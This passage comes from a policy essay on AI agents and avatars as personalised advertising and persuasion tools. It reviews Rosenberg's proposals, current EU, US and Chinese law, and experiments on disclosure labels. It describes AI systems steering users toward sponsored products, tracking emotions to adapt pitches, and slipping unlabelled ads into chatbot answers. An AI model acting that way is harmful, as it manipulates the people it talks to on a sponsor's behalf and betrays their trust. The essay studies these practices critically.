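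Charm may also matter less than Rosenberg expects. He imagines agents that win people's trust with friendly small talk. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people discussed feminism aloud with an AI, which was ingratiating in nearly every conversation. The ingratiation affected how people experienced the exchange, but the researchers found no association between it and changes of opinion. Small talk might still help a salesperson by keeping the customer there long enough to hear the arguments.

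### The forecast for 2025

In early 2025, Rosenberg predicted that AI agents would become a new form of targeted media by the end of the year. Companies brought parts of the idea to market around that time.

On 15 June 2025, AI-driven avatars of the Chinese entrepreneur Luo Yonghao and his co-host presented a livestream on the technology company Baidu's shopping platform. The avatars talked for more than six hours, answered viewers and sold about 55 million yuan ($7.7 million) of goods. Their success fits earlier research, cited in *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025), which found that virtual hosts could compete with human ones. Everyone watched the same show, and viewers had chosen to watch a famous salesman, so the livestream was closer to television shopping than to a server designed for one diner.

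On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the advertisements they see. Rosenberg feared this kind of targeting, based on what people tell a machine in conversation, but Meta's assistant doesn't make the sales pitch itself.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, a few weeks later than Rosenberg had predicted. The company labeled the ads, placed them below ChatGPT's answers, and said they would not influence those answers.

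Political campaigns have come closer to what Rosenberg described. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. In these conversations, an agent talks to one person on a sponsor's behalf, but it has no face or voice and can't see how the voter reacts.

Rosenberg was right about the direction, but by the end of 2025 none of these companies had combined the targeting and the sales pitch in a single agent. The e-book experiment suggests a reason to combine them, since sponsored books sold well only when the chatbot argued for them. An AI company and its advertisers will both know that keeping the assistant out of selling probably means giving up a lot of money.

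## His calls for disclosure and for bans

Few companies are likely to turn that money down voluntarily. In late 2021, in *The metaverse needs aggressive regulation*, Rosenberg argued that governments should step in before the dangers became too embedded in the platforms' business models to remove. His first detailed proposals would mostly have given people a right to know what was happening to them, but by 2026 he preferred to ban the practice.

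### From notices to prohibitions

In *Regulation of the Metaverse*, his March 2022 paper, Rosenberg first considered a remedy that needs no new law. If users paid for virtual worlds, the companies running them would have much less reason to monitor and manipulate anyone. But he wasn't sure that enough people would pay, and the history of social media made him sceptical of self-regulation. He therefore proposed four kinds of rule:

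- Platforms may track movement and gaze, because the technology needs this, but they must soon delete the detailed records and must tell users what they track.
- The law should limit advertising that responds to emotions, and platforms should tell users when they read emotions for promotional purposes.
- Every virtual product placement should carry a visual cue, and users should be able to learn who paid for it.
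- Platforms should use sights and sounds to identify artificial agents, and should disclose whether an agent has a promotional agenda and whether it can analyse the user's emotions.

Later that year, Rosenberg made the feedback loop central to his argument. In October he submitted *The Metaverse* (Rosenberg, 2022) to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, warning that feedback control could violate people's "cognitive liberty". In the April 2023 workshop paper, he asked regulators to consider banning platforms from "closing the loop" around people to persuade them. For example, he suggested a rule against tracking emotional reactions through voice, face or other bodily signals. In 2025 he added that AI agents should state their objectives and have no access to personal data that they could use to sway people.

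Rosenberg brings many of these ideas together in the augmented reality chapter, which went online in January 2026. He argues that a virtual spokesperson should look different from a human representative, announce when it is promoting something and name the sponsor. He wants the law to forbid it to copy the user's face, voice, gestures or way of speaking. He also calls for strict regulation of changes to how people see their surroundings. For example, a shop could brighten the aisle with the expensive products for one customer, and a city could show passers-by a construction fence in place of a homeless encampment.

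Rosenberg (2026) went further in an essay written the same month. He would forbid agents to use feedback loops to talk people into anything they had not explicitly asked for help with. Even when people do ask, he would allow such loops only for medical, health and educational purposes, case by case. He would also require agents to disclose when they speak for a third party, but adds that it would be "even better" to outlaw conversational advertising. He no longer seems to expect subscriptions to protect users much, since he thinks a sponsor may steer even an assistant that its owner pays for.

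The essay is hard to reconcile with the chapter's remark that AI upselling is "not a societal threat". That remark leaves propaganda as the main reason to regulate. Banning conversational advertising would not stop a government from spreading propaganda with agents it built itself, though it might help indirectly, because advertisers would no longer pay to develop the technology. Rosenberg's rule on feedback loops addresses propaganda more directly, since it covers beliefs as well as purchases. In the United States, however, a ban on political persuasion by AI would face a serious First Amendment challenge, because courts protect political speech more strongly than advertising.

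### One car-selling avatar under his rules

Suppose that a carmaker pays the company behind a man's AR glasses to send him an avatar while he looks at cars. It seems human and borrows a little of his own face. It knows that he has two children, and it watches his pupils as it talks. Each of Rosenberg's rules would change something different:

- With a distinct appearance, the avatar could no longer pass for another shopper. It could still use everything it knew about him.
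- A spoken notice and a named sponsor would tell him who was paying for the advice. He could leave, or stay and discount what he heard.
- If the avatar had to state its objective, he would also know that it wanted him to book a test drive that day.
- Without his features, the avatar would lose what is probably a small advantage.
- Without his personal data, it would not know about the children until he mentioned them. A competent salesperson would simply ask.
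- If the law prohibited conversational advertising, the avatar would disappear, and the carmaker would go back to ordinary advertisements.

A ban on feedback loops could be narrow or wide. Under the narrow rule that Rosenberg gave as an example in 2023, the avatar could not watch the man's pupils or analyse his voice. It could still hear him say that the car was too expensive and offer him a cheaper one. In the text experiments, AI persuaded people well without seeing or hearing them, so this rule might not make it much less persuasive. Under a wide rule, the avatar could not adapt to his words either, which would come close to banning AI salespeople.

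It is also unclear what counts as conversational advertising. A car dealer's chatbot that answers a question about boot space and then recommends a larger car is both providing customer service and selling. A total ban might remove useful services along with manipulative ones.

The rule on appearance does very little about a personal assistant such as an ELF. Its owner never mistakes it for a person, but it can still be persuasive, as the talking whale was in the shopping experiment. A single notice at purchase would not tell him which advice is paid for, so he would need a notice each time a sponsor was behind a recommendation, as Rosenberg proposes in his essay.

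### What the law already requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose relevant parts have applied since 2 August 2026, comes closest to his demands for disclosure. Companies whose AI systems deal directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses a system that infers emotions from biometric data must tell the people exposed to it. A customer would therefore have to be told that the car-selling avatar was artificial and, if it used the customer's pupils to infer emotions, that it was doing so. Article 50 doesn't require avatars to have a distinct look or to name their sponsor.

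Article 5 of the same act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, comes closest to his proposed ban on feedback loops. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Paying slightly too much for a decent car is probably not significant harm. The act's preamble also treats ordinary, lawful advertising as acceptable in itself. Article 5 separately bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medicine and safety, but not in shops.

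California's bot disclosure law took effect in July 2019, before Rosenberg made any of these proposals. It forbids anyone to use a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, with intent to deceive that person in order to sell something or influence a vote. Users of bots can comply by clearly disclosing that the bot is a bot. The law meets his demand that artificial agents identify themselves, and unlike most consumer law it covers elections. But a prosecutor has to show intent to deceive, and the law doesn't require the bot to name its sponsor.

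New York's law on synthetic performers took effect in June 2026. An advertiser who knowingly uses a computer-generated human performer in an advertisement must disclose this conspicuously or pay $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law would cover a human-looking avatar if its pitch counts as an advertisement. It would not cover a voice-only ELF, because audio advertisements are exempt. It also doesn't limit what information an avatar may use or how it may adapt.

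China requires the most persistent notices. Since September 2025, its general labelling rules have required visible or audible labels on several kinds of AI-generated content, including synthetic voices and faces. Rules on livestream shopping that took effect in February 2026 require sellers who use AI-generated presenters to keep reminding viewers of it. In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on digital humans in general, which would require prominent labels and special protections for children. These measures support Rosenberg's demand that people should recognise an artificial speaker, although a label on a perfectly human face is weaker than the distinct appearance he wants.

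None of these laws directly requires an assistant to reveal that a particular recommendation is paid for. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would come closer. Article 26 would make AI shopping agents disclose paid suggestions, according to *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks* (Rijo, 2026). Of these rules, this one matters most for an ELF, at least when the ELF helps its owner shop.

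The proposal would also forbid traders to design online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. But it would restrict the use of personal data much less than Rosenberg would. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would ban advertisers from using profiling to target people they know to be minors, and from using sensitive data such as health or political opinions. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but this provision does not include it. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the act would apply only 12 months after it entered into force.

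### Is ordinary consumer law enough?

Disguised advertising was illegal long before simulated customers were possible. In *how do companies prominently disclose ad content in a limitless space?*, a commentary on metaverse marketing, the lawyer Justus points out that traditional advertising law also applies in virtual worlds. Under FTC guidance, it is deceptive to present an advertisement as something else.

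The simulated couple in the coffeehouse, who praise a car they never bought, would also be an unusually clear violation of two more specific rules. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits traders from falsely posing as consumers. In the United States, an FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 bans testimonials from customers who don't exist. So Rosenberg is wrong to suggest in the chapter that, without new regulation, the platform would have no obligation to tell the man that the couple are advertising.

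He has a stronger case on three other points. Consumer law deals mainly with what a seller claims or hides, and an avatar can adapt to a customer while telling the truth and naming its sponsor. Most consumer law also doesn't cover political persuasion. Enforcement would be difficult too, because only one person hears each conversation. A misleading television advertisement reaches rival companies, journalists and regulators, any of whom can complain, but the man in the coffeehouse doesn't know that he has seen an advertisement. Regulators could make violations much easier to prove by requiring platforms to keep records of what their agents tell people, though this would conflict somewhat with Rosenberg's wish to limit stored data.

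General principles also don't settle how to disclose advertising in new media. In *The FTC Needs to Update Its .com Disclosures Guidance* (2022), the advertising watchdog TINA.org asked the agency to address AI-generated avatars that promote brands, as well as sponsored content inside virtual worlds and games. A notice at the top of a web page has no obvious equivalent in a space where the user can look in any direction. Rosenberg sensibly suggests that a sponsored object could glow and that a spokesperson should announce itself aloud.

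### Whether labels protect people

An early experiment suggested that disclosure could sharply reduce an artificial salesperson's sales. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company to receive sales calls from a voice chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a machine, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

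That result dates from a time when few people had talked to a capable AI. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot thought it was less knowledgeable and less caring, although it was just as competent. The effect was weaker among customers with previous experience of AI, which far more people have now. Disclosure also made the calls much shorter, so it may have reduced sales largely because customers heard less of the chatbot's pitch, rather than because those who listened found its arguments less convincing.

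*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) is a more recent study that measured persuasion itself. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds.

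The same seems to hold in conversation. Boissin and colleagues (2025) had people discuss conspiracy theories and similar beliefs with an AI, and told some of them it was a human expert. The AI weakened the beliefs about equally in both groups.

These labels disclosed that the speaker was an AI but not that somebody was paying it, which is more useful information for a customer. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues tested that too, and explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's success in steering people to the paid books. This weakens the case for Rosenberg's minimum rules. However, a notice spoken by an avatar might attract more attention than a label on a screen, and a buyer might take it more seriously when choosing a car than when choosing an e-book.

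Disclosure can damage trust without much reducing influence. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes research in which a chatbot worked personalised advertisements into its answers. Participants often failed to notice the advertisements, and they rated answers more highly when the advertisements were unlabelled. Once they knew about the advertising, they found it manipulative and trusted the chatbot less. Many also said the AI had affected their decisions. Advertisers may dislike that loss of trust, but labelled advertisements might still have sold the products.

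The experiments suggest that a label helps people mainly when it leads them to walk away or cut the conversation short, and does less for those who hear the whole pitch. That makes labels more useful against a stranger in a car park than against an ELF, whose owner wants to keep listening to it for other reasons. In *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, Pachal (2026) finds disclosure rules for AI answers reasonable-sounding, but he thinks the harder question is whom the agent serves.

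Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, makes a similar complaint about the Digital Fairness Act in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes the act's new prohibitions but objects that it still leaves too much of the work to users. A person who talks to an assistant all day can't reasonably assess the motive behind every recommendation.

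### What to ban

Some critics would ban lifelike artificial people altogether. Dennett, whose warning about "counterfeit people" Seth quoted, argued in 2023 that making them should be a crime, as counterfeiting money is. Such a ban would spare regulators from having to prove that an avatar had deceived or harmed anyone. It would also protect people from fraud and political deception, which advertising rules don't cover.

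But the ban would block many harmless uses. Film-makers and game designers use lifelike characters that deceive nobody, and a person who has lost the ability to speak might want a realistic avatar. A ban on using such characters without disclosure would allow most of these uses. Neither version would stop a cartoon animal from selling cars, and a ban on lifelike people would not affect the ELF.

Rosenberg's proposal to outlaw conversational advertising covers the ELF, but it may also cover a dealer's clearly labelled avatar that sells the dealer's own cars. A narrower rule could forbid companies from accepting money for what a personal assistant recommends to its owner. The dealer could keep the avatar, and the customer could ask an assistant with no stake in the sale whether the price was fair. This rule would also be easier to enforce than a ban on feedback loops, because a regulator could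 trace payments instead of deciding whether an agent had adapted too skilfully to the person it was talking to.
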